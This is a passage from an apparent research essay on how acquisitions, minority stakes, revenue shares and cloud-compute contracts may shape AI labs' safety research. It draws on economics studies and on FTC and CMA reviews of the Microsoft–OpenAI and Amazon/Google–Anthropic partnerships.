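Large technology companies close many of the products they buy. *Big Tech Acquisitions And The Ghost Products* (Gautier, 2024) tracks 300 companies that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2021. About 30% still offered products under their original name, and 6% had become part of the buyer's own services. The buyer or the acquired company had announced the end of another 14%. The remaining half had no working website, and no announcement had been made. In the wider sample, almost 30% of the companies bought were AI-related.

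Gautier cannot tell whether a product disappeared because it threatened the buyer, because it failed, or because the buyer only wanted the staff. A related study he co-wrote looks at patents instead of products. After an acquisition, buyers cited the acquired patents more often for about a year and a half, and then less and less. This suggests that buyers develop the technology further, but not for long.

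Several researchers doubt that killer acquisitions are common in technology. An article in the Network Law Review describes a 2020 analysis of 409 purchases by Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, only a few of which could even begin to fit the pattern. It also cites a 2023 study of technology mergers reviewed by the European Commission, which found no support for the idea. In *“Killer Acquisitions” Reexamined* (2024), the law professor Jonathan Barnett calls the concern about digital markets "economic hyperbole". However, a sample of reviewed mergers will miss most small purchases, and the drug evidence suggests that deals designed to avoid review are the ones to worry about.

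Mobile apps show more clearly how products that survive an acquisition can change. Affeldt and Kesler (2021), in *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions*, identified 54 apps that the same five companies acquired between 2015 and 2019. The buyers discontinued half of them, mostly smaller apps that collected less private data. They changed how they made money from the rest, which became free but requested more access to personal information, such as location or contacts.

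The purchases also affected competing apps, which became 2.8 percentage points less likely to release an update in a given quarter. Their developers added fewer features, put more effort into their other apps, and launched fewer new apps in the affected markets. Affeldt and Kesler allowed for general trends by comparing these apps with competitors of apps that the five companies bought later. An incumbent can therefore influence the direction of research at companies in which it has no stake. The same could happen in AI if independent researchers avoided topics that they expected a lab with a wealthy backer to dominate.

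### What carries over to AI labs

Google bought DeepMind outright, so the takeover studies apply most directly to that lab. Even for DeepMind, none of the studies' percentages can serve as an estimate for safety research.

Part of the problem is that safety research is harder to track than drug development. A drug project keeps its registered trial, target disease and recognised sequence of tests when its owner changes, whereas a project on whether AI models conceal their aims has none of these. A two-year gap in its researchers' publications could mean that they finished the project, folded it into another or redefined the question after a surprising result. There is also no obvious way to define overlap. Cunningham and colleagues warn that technology companies differ from drug companies because patents protect their work less well, skilled staff matter more and data are scarce.

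Seru's finding applies better to safety research than the killer-acquisition result does, because most safety research does not compete with a buyer's products. Much of this research is long-term and hard for a head office to evaluate. A large company that bought a safety lab might gradually fund less of its unusual work, even if the company had nothing against safety. But citations to patents are a poor measure of this research, because safety researchers mostly publish papers and a safety result can be valuable without leading to an invention.

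Control makes an even bigger difference. In Seru's account, novelty falls because a head office moves money among the divisions it owns. An investor with 15% of a lab and no votes does not set the lab's research budget, so this mechanism should be absent unless the investor gains similar control through a contract or the lab's dependence on it. Researchers also keep the same employer after a minority investment, so fewer should leave than after a takeover. Those who object to a change can often find work at another lab, and the risk of losing them gives managers a reason to resist the investor.

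The evidence that inventors adapt their work to the buyer is harder to apply to a lab that takes investment without being acquired. *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries* starts from the idea that contracts are a poor way to get one company to tailor its work to another's. Once a company has tailored its work, that work is worth less to anyone else, so the partner can demand better terms. A merger removes that danger. An independent lab therefore has a reason to keep its research useful on any provider's computers, and should adapt less to an investor than an acquired company adapts to its owner. That reason is much weaker for a lab that already depends on one provider's chips.

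## What happens to research under minority stakes, alliances and sponsorship

Large companies have bought minority stakes in startups since the 1960s, usually through an in-house fund called a corporate venture capital arm. These investments resemble the AI deals more closely than takeovers do, because the investor has a business interest in the startup's work but doesn't own the startup. Companies also sponsor research at other firms under contract, sometimes without buying any shares.

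Economists usually compare startups that have a corporate investor with startups that have only independent venture capitalists, who invest purely for financial return. This is close to comparing an AI lab funded by a cloud company with one funded by a pension fund.

### Corporate investors and the amount of research

Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian (2014), in *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation*, studied 2,129 venture-backed companies that went public between 1980 and 2004. At least one corporate fund had invested in 462 of them. In the three years before going public, these companies produced 26.9% more patents than the rest, and each patent received 17.6% more citations from later ones. In the four years from the listing onward, they produced 44.9% more patents, and each patent received 13.2% more citations.

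Corporate funds may pick better startups. To reduce this selection effect, the economists matched companies with similar characteristics and found gaps of about the same size. They also looked at venture-backed startups that never went public. Those that got their first money from a corporate fund had been about as inventive as the others until then, but pulled ahead over the next five years. The same was true among startups that their investors eventually wrote off.

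Chemmanur and colleagues suggest two reasons. Startups did better when their technology was close to the parent company's business, probably because the parent could judge and advise on the work. Corporate funds were also more patient. An independent fund normally has to wind up after ten years, and its managers keep about a fifth of the profits, while a corporate fund has no fixed end date and usually pays its managers a salary and bonus. Corporate funds kept financing startups for longer before giving up on them, and startups with patient investors patented more. A strategic investor's reluctance to end a project, which Arping and Falconieri had presented as a weakness, can also give slow research time to work.

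Seru, by contrast, found that research became less novel after full mergers. This difference supports the view that the loss of novelty depends on control of the research budget.

Chemmanur and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out selection. A bigger weakness for the question of redirection is that they measured how much companies invented and how often others cited it. Those measures wouldn't show whether a startup that filed 40% more patents had also dropped the one project its investor disliked.

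### Corporate investors and the direction of research

Wang (2024) looked for this kind of change in the working paper *Dancing with the Giants*, using data on 62,065 startups and 1,941 corporate funds between 1982 and 2023. Most corporate funds invest straight from the parent company's cash, and Wang used this to separate the effect of an investment from the investor's choice of startup. If a conglomerate's aircraft division has an unusually good year, for example, the conglomerate's fund has more to spend on software startups for reasons unrelated to those startups. Wang combined these windfalls with each fund's past preferences to predict which startups would get money as a result.

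Wang then sorted each startup's patents by whether they fell within the corporate parent's industries. Wang also sorted them by whether their text suggested fast-moving technology that tends to replace existing products, which Wang calls disruptive, or technology that complements those products.

When a corporate fund invested before a startup's first major funding round, the startup filed fewer disruptive patents in the field of the fund's parent company over the next five years. The number of other patents it filed did not fall significantly. When the fund invested late, after the third major round, the startup filed more disruptive and complementary patents outside the parent's field. It also filed slightly more complementary patents within the field, though this increase was only marginally significant.

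The replacement effect predicts the early-stage result. An early investor tends to get a larger share of the company and has longer to influence its plans, while a late one has to deal with existing investors. Startups that took early corporate money were also more likely to fail and less likely to go public, even though corporate investment reduced failures on average.

The direction of these results is more useful than their size. Wang estimates that a rise of one percentage point in the chance of corporate investment raises the chance of going public by 2.87 points. If a startup's chance of investment rose from zero to 100%, its chance of going public would rise by 287 points, which is impossible. Only about 0.6% of the observations involve an actual investment, and a straight-line model can give absurd answers when extended that far beyond the data.

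The comparison group also mixes startups that found another investor after missing out on corporate money with startups that got nothing. When Wang held the amount of funding constant, the reduction in failures was no longer significant, but the higher chance of going public remained. Money therefore seems to explain the startups' survival, and the parent's other help seems to explain some of their later success. The patent results don't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the other help.

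Wang's findings are compatible with those of Chemmanur and colleagues, since a startup can produce more research overall but less of the kind that threatens its investor. Most safety research would fall into the categories that held steady or grew. Timing may matter too. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI resembles the early investments in Wang's study more than the large rounds of 2026 do.

### The startups that stay away

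Studies of completed investments leave out every startup that turned the money down. *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition (2009)* analyses 1,646 young companies that raised money in the 1990s. Where patents and similar rights gave weak protection, a corporation was less likely to invest in a startup whose invention was in the same industry as the corporation's products, but where protection was strong, it was more likely to. The paper's explanation is that a corporation won't invest until it has seen the invention, and a founder who fears imitation won't show it.

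In *Swimming with Sharks*, Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt followed 701 US technology startups through their funding rounds from 1979 to 2003. Corporations invested in about a fifth of the rounds. Of the predictors of corporate investment they compared, a startup's need for money was the strongest. A one-standard-deviation rise in that need made corporate investment 10% more likely, compared with 4% for a similar rise in the need for manufacturing help. Startups also took corporate money more often in later rounds, when their technology and plans were harder to copy or change, and in industries where trade secrets gave good protection. Strong patents made no detectable difference, perhaps because they deterred corporations as much as they reassured founders.

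The researchers also interviewed founders and investors. An executive at a chemical company said owning part of a startup let the company steer the startup's work far more than an ordinary research contract would. One venture capitalist warned that a startup that takes corporate money too soon "becomes a development arm for the corporation".

Several corporate investors told Katila and colleagues that they preferred not to have a board seat, because a director has a duty to the startup that might conflict with their employer's interests. But in a 2021 survey cited by Wang, most managers of corporate funds wanted either a seat or observer rights. Observer rights may appeal to both groups, since they give an investor information without a director's duty. One software founder also preferred that the investor be an observer, because the board could still meet without the investor.

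*Swimming with Sharks* explains who accepts corporate money but covers what happens afterward in much less depth. It also measures manufacturing needs and legal protection by industry, so it can't distinguish a well-protected startup from a vulnerable one in the same industry. Still, it weakens the reassuring idea from Hellmann's model that labs expecting conflict with an incumbent will avoid its money. A lab that needs billions of dollars and a supply of chips may expect the conflict and have no alternative.

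Having several backers may help protect a lab. Battistini (2015) describes a follow-up study in which a startup's relationships could protect it where secrecy or timing could not, and recommends that founders build varied connections early. Anthropic's many investors might offer this protection, although the largest are incumbents with similar interests.

Investors also enter and leave these relationships for their own reasons. Ma finds in *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* that companies open venture arms after their own innovation deteriorates and close them when it recovers. They favour startups that work on similar technology but know different things. In *From Failure to Innovation* (Zhang, 2025), parent companies later cited the patents of failed startups they had funded, especially patents on technology that was new to them. An investor can therefore learn enough from a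 lab to lose interest in supporting it. A lab that relied on one such investor for its safety budget could lose that money because the investor's own research had improved.

### Investors that own shares in competitors

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each have shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor in both labs has a reason to discourage them from competing with each other, even if it sells no AI products itself.

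Suppose an investor owns 20% of each of two drug startups. If the trailing startup finishes its drug, it will earn 10 after costs but take 15 from the leader. The investor would gain 2 from the trailing startup and lose 3 on the leader, and so would prefer the trailing startup to stop. If the investor owned shares only in the trailing startup, they would simply gain 2.

Taylor, Li and Liu (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, tested this with data on drug startups and their venture investors. According to Knowledge at Wharton, their university's online magazine, the data covered 1,045 early-stage drug projects at 481 US startups, and 39% of the startups shared a venture investor with a close competitor. They found that after a competitor made progress on a similar drug, a startup was less likely to advance its own project or get more venture funding if the two companies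 shared an investor.

Knowledge at Wharton gives the example of NEA, a venture firm that had invested in both Intarcia and Rhythm Pharmaceuticals when each was running early trials of an obesity drug. Rhythm's drug reached the second phase of trials by December 2012. NEA then stopped funding Intarcia, which dropped its obesity drug and turned to diabetes. In the wider data, startups that had fallen behind also moved into areas where they no longer competed. Other venture firms often did not replace the money that the shared investor withdrew.

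Some of this may benefit the public. The effects were stronger when research was expensive, which is consistent with investors avoiding paying twice for the same work. Drug categories with more shared ownership also produced more approved drugs per dollar of venture funding, though this correlation doesn't establish cause. But the effects were also stronger when there was little other competition, which suggests that investors wanted to protect the surviving project's profits. Taylor and colleagues conclude that shared ownership has both social benefits and social costs.

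The main weakness is that investors choose which competing startups to back. A venture firm may fund two similar companies while planning to keep only the winner, so the second might have struggled to raise money elsewhere. The firm also has considerable control, and the funding results were stronger for investors with larger stakes. A shareholder without votes can still decline to invest again, as NEA did with Intarcia, but a lab with several willing funders can survive that.

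Evidence from technology startups is less alarming. Leccese finds that a startup whose investor had already backed a competitor raised more money than startups without a shared investor. The competitor funded first usually lost out, unless the investor funded both in the same year. If investors in AI labs behaved like this, the first lab an incumbent funded would have more reason to worry than the second.

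Shared ownership could also increase some kinds of research. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation*, start from the fact that companies do too little research when others get much of the benefit. For example, a safety method might cost one lab 10 to develop, save that lab 8 in expected accident losses and, once published, save a second lab another 8. The first lab would lose 2. An investor with 15% of both labs would get 15% of the labs' combined gain of 6, or 0.9, so it would want the first lab to do the research and publish it.

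*Innovation* found that shared ownership was associated with less innovation the more similar companies' products were, and with more innovation the more similar their technologies were. AI labs have similar products and similar technologies, so we can't predict the effect on them from this overall pattern. But it suggests considering different kinds of research separately. A new model mainly takes customers from other labs, whereas a good way of detecting concealed aims in models could help those labs too.

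An investor trying to save money could still cut safety work that other people would want to keep. For example, if teams at two labs both study concealed aims in AI models, each can catch the other's mistakes. The public gains from that independent check even if it adds nothing to the investor's profits, but the investor might see the second team as wasteful duplication.

### Financial investors narrow research too

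Venture investors with no products of their own also push companies to abandon projects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how biotech startups choose which drugs to advance in *How Does VC Activism Backfire in Startup Experimentation?* Investors with smaller, more focused portfolios gave their startups more attention, but those startups progressed more slowly in clinical trials and were less likely to go public. They tended to drop drugs because other projects took priority, not because of poor results or a lack of money.

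According to an account of the research in ProMarket, investors want a startup to develop its leading drug far enough to sell shares to the public, so they concentrate resources on it. If that drug fails, as most do, the startup has nothing else to develop. A similar focus on a flagship model before a stock-market listing could take resources from an AI lab's long-term safety research, and outsiders might blame the lab's cloud investor because of the timing.

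Financial terms can also affect research. *Venture Capital Contract Design and Innovation* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines 741 contracts from startups' first major funding rounds between 2002 and 2016. Some contracts protected investors heavily against losses, for example by letting them recover their money first and then share in what was left. Startups with such terms later produced fewer patents and citations. The effect was small in the first year, peaked in the second and had faded by the third. It was weaker when more investors took part. Investors may demand these terms when a startup's research already looks doubtful, so the terms may not have caused the whole decline.

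These findings make the passive pension fund a strict baseline. If a lab could realistically have raised the same money only from active venture investors, it might have lost some of its unusual research anyway. In a study that compared cloud investors only with passive shareholders, that loss would look like an effect of cloud companies.

### Research sponsored under contract

Drug companies often pay small biotechnology firms to develop a treatment, and the two sides negotiate over who will control the work. Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, tracked 25 rights that a contract could give the funder, including the right to shelve a project. They tested a theory that each right will go to whichever side can make best use of it, provided the research firm has enough money to hold out for that arrangement. Across the 200 contracts they studied, research firms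 in better financial health kept more control.

ALZA, an American drug-delivery company, is an extreme example. When it signed an alliance with the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy in January 1978, ALZA had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned. Ciba-Geigy got eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's board, a large majority on the committee that approved research projects, and the power to block alliances with anyone else.

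Despite this control, ALZA's researchers went around Ciba-Geigy's managers or ignored their instructions, and the Swiss company gave up and sold back its shares in 1981. Ciba-Geigy may also have demanded control because it doubted the judgement of ALZA's leaders, who had directed research poorly during the 1970s.

In 1991, managers at ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, feared that a partner would drag out talks until the company was nearly out of money. To avoid this, they sold shares to the public in May before signing an alliance in December. ImmuLogic kept many rights in the alliance, including an equal role in planning US marketing.

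Repligen's 1992 contract with the drug company Eli Lilly was more balanced. Repligen kept much of the control over its main drug, a treatment for inflammation after heart attacks. Lilly controlled the marketing and could closely review any product development on the side. Lilly extended the project in June 1995 but withdrew three months later, citing changed priorities. An AI lab could face similar treatment if a funder regarded its models as the main project and its safety experiments as a sideline.

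Lerner and Merges's result held when they controlled for the year of each deal, which suggests that changing contract fashions didn't explain it. Their findings on a project's stage of development were less clear. Funders appeared to get more rights over early projects, contrary to what the theory led Lerner and Merges to expect, but the firms behind those projects may also have been poorer. A larger limitation is that they measured what contracts allowed, not what funders did. A funder may go years without using its right to shelve a project, or may get a project shelved just by asking.

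Sponsors hold some control over research to stop researchers from spending the money on something else. Lerner and Malmendier (2010), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, argue that this risk is greatest when a contract can't name a specific product, because the sponsor then can't clearly prove that the researchers have used the money elsewhere. Their solution is to give the sponsor the right to end the agreement and take broad rights to the results, but make that right costly to use.

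Without a termination cost, a sponsor might end a successful project just to take all the rights. Suppose the sponsor's share of a properly run project is worth 20, while ending the agreement and taking all the rights would be worth 24. A termination cost of 6 reduces the 24 to 18, so the sponsor continues. If the researchers divert much of the money, continuing may be worth only 10, while taking the rights may be worth 17. Even after the cost, taking the rights is worth 11, so the sponsor ends the agreement. Researchers who foresee this have a reason to do the agreed work.

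Lerner and Malmendier tested the idea on 580 biotechnology agreements and found that termination rights were more common when the parties couldn't specify the research in advance. The pattern fits their explanation, but funders may also want an easy exit from vague projects because such projects are risky. Lerner and Malmendier used other differences between the firms and their sponsors to argue against that alternative.

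Safety research is often hard to specify in advance, so a sponsor might reasonably ask for similar rights over it. Those rights would also let the sponsor treat an awkward research question as a departure from the agreed work. The threat of cancellation can influence a lab even if the sponsor never cancels a project, and a record of completed projects would not reveal that influence.

### Which relationship an AI lab most resembles

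A lab that depends on its investor for computing power is most like a research firm in an alliance. In both cases the funder provides something the smaller party needs and can't quickly replace, and the contract reflects how badly each side needed the deal when they signed it. A lab that negotiates during a chip shortage may give up rights it still lacks long after the shortage ends. A lab with several suppliers and plenty of cash is closer to ImmuLogic's position than ALZA's.

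Studies of corporate venture capital are a better guide to what an investor might want, and they give some reason for optimism about safety research. Corporate investors are patient, and the clearest evidence that they suppress research involves inventions that would replace their own products. Financial investors are sometimes quicker to cut projects. If a lab kept control of its agenda, it could therefore do more safety research with a cloud company as a minority investor than with a venture capitalist.

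Two of the most worrying possibilities for AI labs are that investors will delay or suppress embarrassing results and that products will get less testing before release. Patents and drug trials are poor evidence on both. Patents are public documents, so they can't show that a sponsor withheld a result, and patent counts don't record how long a company tested a finished product before selling it.

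## What the investment contracts allow investors to do

Most investment contracts with AI labs are confidential, so outsiders can't count the rights that each one gives the investor, as Lerner and Merges did for funders in 200 biotechnology contracts. They learn about the terms mainly from competition regulators and from the documents Anthropic filed before its shares began trading.

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on information that the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over. That information runs to September 2024. FTC staff removed many details to protect trade secrets, and often report only that "at least one" partnership includes a particular right. Anthropic has since filed many of its own contracts, but the public versions leave out chip prices, revenue targets and amounts of capacity (Rijo,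 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

### Shares and votes

Amazon and Google hold their Anthropic shares as Class N stock. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares have the same rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, except that their holders can vote only when the law requires it. Delaware law, for example, generally lets a class of shareholders vote on a change that would damage its rights. Without ordinary votes, Amazon and Google can't choose directors or replace the managers who set the research budget.

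Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. A buyer of Amazon's shares could therefore cast votes that Amazon can't. Those votes would have little effect, because the founders control a majority of the general vote and a trust elects most of the directors.

Microsoft's votes at OpenAI were also limited. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that a 2023 agreement gave Microsoft only the kind of voting rights that typically protect financial investors. When the CMA published its findings, OpenAI was planning to become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and the CMA could not tell what rights Microsoft would receive.

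The Anthropic figures in the table are those Lichtenberg takes from the final prospectus, with shares valued at the offer price of $83. The OpenAI figures come from a joint announcement by Microsoft and OpenAI in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. Microsoft's percentage has probably fallen since, because OpenAI has raised money from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank.

| | Amazon in Anthropic | Google in Anthropic | Microsoft in OpenAI |
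|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the lab | 14.6% | 13.4% | About 27% (October 2025) |
| Value of the stake | $161 billion | $147 billion | About $135 billion (October 2025) |
| Computing the lab has promised to buy | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | $250 billion on top of earlier contracts |

Amazon made much of its investment in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Amazon's claim under the notes at 1.84 billion shares, worth about $152.8 billion at the offer price. Full conversion would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%, but Lichtenberg reports that the notes can convert only while its stake is at or below 12%, a cap that Amazon chose not to waive for the listing.

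The 12% cap and the 14.6% stake probably use different share counts, which would explain how the stake can exceed the cap. Amazon's $161 billion is only 10.7% of Anthropic's reported valuation of $1.5 trillion, which presumably includes shares that Anthropic has not yet issued. Converting the rest of the notes would not give Amazon more votes, but by the reasoning in the earlier example of a delayed release, it would bring Amazon's interests somewhat closer to Anthropic's.

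Other suppliers also own shares. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Broadcom and three other chip companies together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's stock at the offer price, or about 2.4% of the company. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that in November 2025 Microsoft had already promised to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

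### Board seats, consultation and consent

Directors help approve a company's budget, including its research spending, but a list of formal board seats can reveal little about an investor's ties to the board. Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The CMA found that Microsoft never used this right, and the 2023 agreements left it out. However, FTC staff point out that Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

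Microsoft gained the right to an observer on OpenAI's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would still give Microsoft information and would hold regular meetings with its stakeholders, partly to strengthen "collaboration across safety and security".

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes Amazon's right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, and to raise concerns about those issues. The published decision redacts the details. A plan to postpone a flagship model would almost certainly count as a significant business issue, but a small study of whether models conceal their aims probably would not. The right is therefore more likely to affect release decisions than the choice of research projects.

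The FTC's staff also found that at least one cloud company receives advance notice of important decisions. Notice lets an investor object while the lab can still change the decision, but the lab doesn't have to agree. The staff say the companies used their consultation rights to different extents.

A right of consent is stronger because the lab needs the investor's approval. The CMA examined consent provisions in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreements that concerned OpenAI's commercial activities. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The published text doesn't show that Microsoft stopped it. Microsoft seems to have accepted another proposal, to put ChatGPT features on Apple devices.

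### Exclusivity, equal treatment and licences

A lab that runs short of computing can easily cut safety experiments, and if it has an exclusive supplier, it can't get more computing elsewhere. Suppose a lab expects 100 units of computing and plans to use 60 for training models, 30 for serving customers and 10 for safety experiments. If the supplier delivers only 90 and the lab keeps training and customer service at their planned levels, it has no computing left for the safety experiments.

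For several years, OpenAI had to get all its computing from Microsoft. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build extra capacity with others, mainly for research and training. Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal under the October 2025 terms.

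Anthropic has been freer to use several suppliers. The CMA found that Anthropic's 2023 computing arrangement with Amazon was not exclusive. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed new agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, five gigawatts from Google and Broadcom, and further chips from SpaceX. It still called Amazon's cloud division its "primary cloud provider and training partner".

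A contract can also require equal treatment, or parity. One cloud company said internally that it had sought equal timing, features, prices, marketing and sales commissions for its partner's models. The FTC's staff found that in at least one partnership, the lab could not release a model through its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud.

That condition could interfere with a cautious release. A lab might want to offer a risky model first to a few customers on its own service, where its staff can watch for misuse. If the model also had to appear on the partner's cloud, the lab would need to arrange similar monitoring there or postpone the whole release. The contract may contain an exception for safety, but the FTC's account doesn't describe one.

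Licences can also give an investor rights to a lab's technology. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property that excluded some technology, including anything that counted as artificial general intelligence. In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and to its confidential research methods until 2030 at the latest. If OpenAI stopped selling a model because its researchers had found a danger, a partner with such rights might still be able to sell it. This wouldn't change what the researchers study, but it could reduce the effect of their findings.

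### Revenue shares

Partners that share a lab's revenue have a stronger interest in its sales than ordinary shareholders do. Suppose a model brings in 40 in revenue a quarter and costs 35 to provide, including a fee of 4 that the lab owes a cloud company whether or not the model makes a profit. If the lab withdraws the model for a quarter, a 15% shareholder loses 0.75, its share of the profit of 5, while the cloud company loses its whole fee of 4.

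FTC staff found revenue-sharing in multiple partnerships and cited press reports that some cloud companies also receive part of what a lab earns through its own service. Microsoft and OpenAI each share revenue with the other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep a fee when customers buy Anthropic's models through their cloud marketplaces. These sales account for about 44% of Anthropic's recent revenue. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's fees to these sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year.

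A cloud company could threaten to promote Anthropic's models less, but if it carried out the threat, it would lose fees and might send customers to a competing marketplace. The threat would be more credible if the company's own models were good enough to replace Anthropic's.

### Cloud commitments

Anthropic must pay Amazon and Google minimum amounts "regardless of actual usage". These payments average about $11 billion a year to Amazon and $16.5 billion a year to Google over the length of each contract. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, the two minimums would equal about 40% of its annual revenue. They make up roughly a quarter of Anthropic's total computing commitments, which are $895.4 billion according to the same article.

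In the earlier example of a delayed release, the lab saved 8 on computing by pausing and came out 2 ahead, while its cloud investor lost sales. If the 8 is part of a guaranteed minimum, the lab has to pay it anyway, so pausing leaves the lab 6 worse off and the cloud company loses no sales. The lab would then decide against the pause without any pressure from the investor.

However, the lab has already paid for the idle computing, so it could run safety experiments on it at almost no extra cost. If those experiments were worth more than 6 to the lab, the pause would be worthwhile again. A guaranteed minimum can therefore help safety research when a lab has spare capacity and harm it when the lab is short of money.

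Anthropic seems to have had little spare capacity in the third quarter of 2026. It spent about $5 billion on short-term computing and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million. The guaranteed minimums would matter more if demand for its models fell.

At least one of the companies said publicly that its investment was separate from the cloud commitment and that different teams had handled the two. Internal documents from more than one company suggested the two were linked. One company listed the chance to secure a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. Another wrote that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally. This supports the idea that a cloud company can often replace the sales it loses when a lab pauses.

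Changing cloud providers is slow. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and FTC staff found signs in its public code that the move was still under way 17 months later. Switching is harder for labs that use Amazon's or Google's own chips, because software written for one company's chips must be changed to run on another's. A lab may therefore depend on a provider much more than its minimum spending commitment suggests.

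### Money released at milestones

An investor can also make funding conditional on the lab meeting a target. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, while Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) describes Amazon's deal as $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion over time.

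The revenue targets could affect safety testing. In the original version of the pause example, the lab gained 2 by delaying its release. If the delay also made it miss a target, and waiting longer for the investor's money meant a loss of 3, delaying would leave the lab worse off by 1, so it would release the model on time. A pension fund could set the same target, so this effect doesn't depend on the investor selling computing. It depends on how much the lab needs the money and whether other investors would provide it.

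Capacity targets create less pressure to release a model early. They may instead encourage a lab to keep expanding on one provider's machines, which makes it harder to switch providers later.

Amazon's terms suggest that it had considerable bargaining power. It invested in Anthropic in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, although other investors had bought in at $380 billion in February and some had since offered valuations above $800 billion. Anthropic may have accepted the lower valuation because Amazon could also provide scarce computing power.

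EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports that any shares Google bought at the listing would reduce a separate financing facility. So the roughly $10 billion that Google then spent on shares was not all extra funding.

Broadcom supplies Anthropic with chips, owns shares in it and lends to it. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes as payment for chip rental. Anthropic can't draw this credit as cash, so it can't use it to hire safety researchers. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. After three years, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.31 billion at the lower rate and $1.47 billion at the higher one. Such debt saves a lab money now but increases the revenue it will need later.

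### Access to technical and business information

The partnerships give investors access to technical knowledge as well as financial reports. FTC staff found that at least one partnership allows the two companies to place engineers in each other's teams. One company called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for sharing technical knowledge. At least one cloud company could use the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on those outputs. One document described the risk that cloud companies might clone their partners' research.

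A lab that worries about an investor copying its work may share less, but sharing can improve safety. If the investor learns how to test for hidden goals and uses the method on its own models, the lab's research helps more people.

Joint chip design is the clearest case of an investor affecting what a lab's technical staff work on. Anthropic has said it works closely with Amazon's engineers on future versions of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. At least one cloud company valued its partnership with a major lab partly because the partnership kept the lab from training its models solely on a competitor's chips. *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries* found a similar pattern in acquisitions, where acquired inventors moved toward the buyer's technology. Joint chip design affects engineering more than safety research, although the same people may be able to do both.

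FTC staff also discussed how cloud companies might use such information, make it harder for labs to leave, or limit other developers' access to computing. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted to publish the report but dissented from that part. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson called it speculation and argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. He agreed that regulators should stop large technology companies from weakening a competitive threat by controlling AI developers.

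The dissent is a good reason not to treat the staff's predictions as findings, but it does not cast doubt on their account of the contracts, which Ferguson considered valuable. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, also suggested studying whether contracts between these companies include design requirements that change consumer products in ways that restrict free speech. She did not claim to have found such terms. Requirements on how a model behaves could also direct safety research, for example toward filters that a cloud company wants for its customers.

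Anthropic itself has since warned in its prospectus that the conflicts of interest with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It says cloud providers may put their own computing needs, or those of competing labs in which they have invested, ahead of Anthropic's, and may learn things about Anthropic that help their competing products. Companies list many unlikely risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions, so the warning is not evidence that any of this has happened.

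### How the UK authority judged the partnerships

The CMA has gone further than the FTC in judging how much influence these rights give investors. UK law lets it review a deal as a merger if one company gains "material influence" over another, meaning it can materially affect the other company's policy. De facto control is a higher level of influence, where the investor can determine that policy. "Policy" means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims.

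The CMA considers votes, board seats, loans, supply contracts and how much one company depends on the other. Weil, a law firm, notes that the AI investigations gave the CMA a chance to consider whether contracts alone can create material influence. In an earlier case, the CMA accepted that Microsoft did not have material influence over the French lab Mistral.

Its findings on the three larger partnerships differed.

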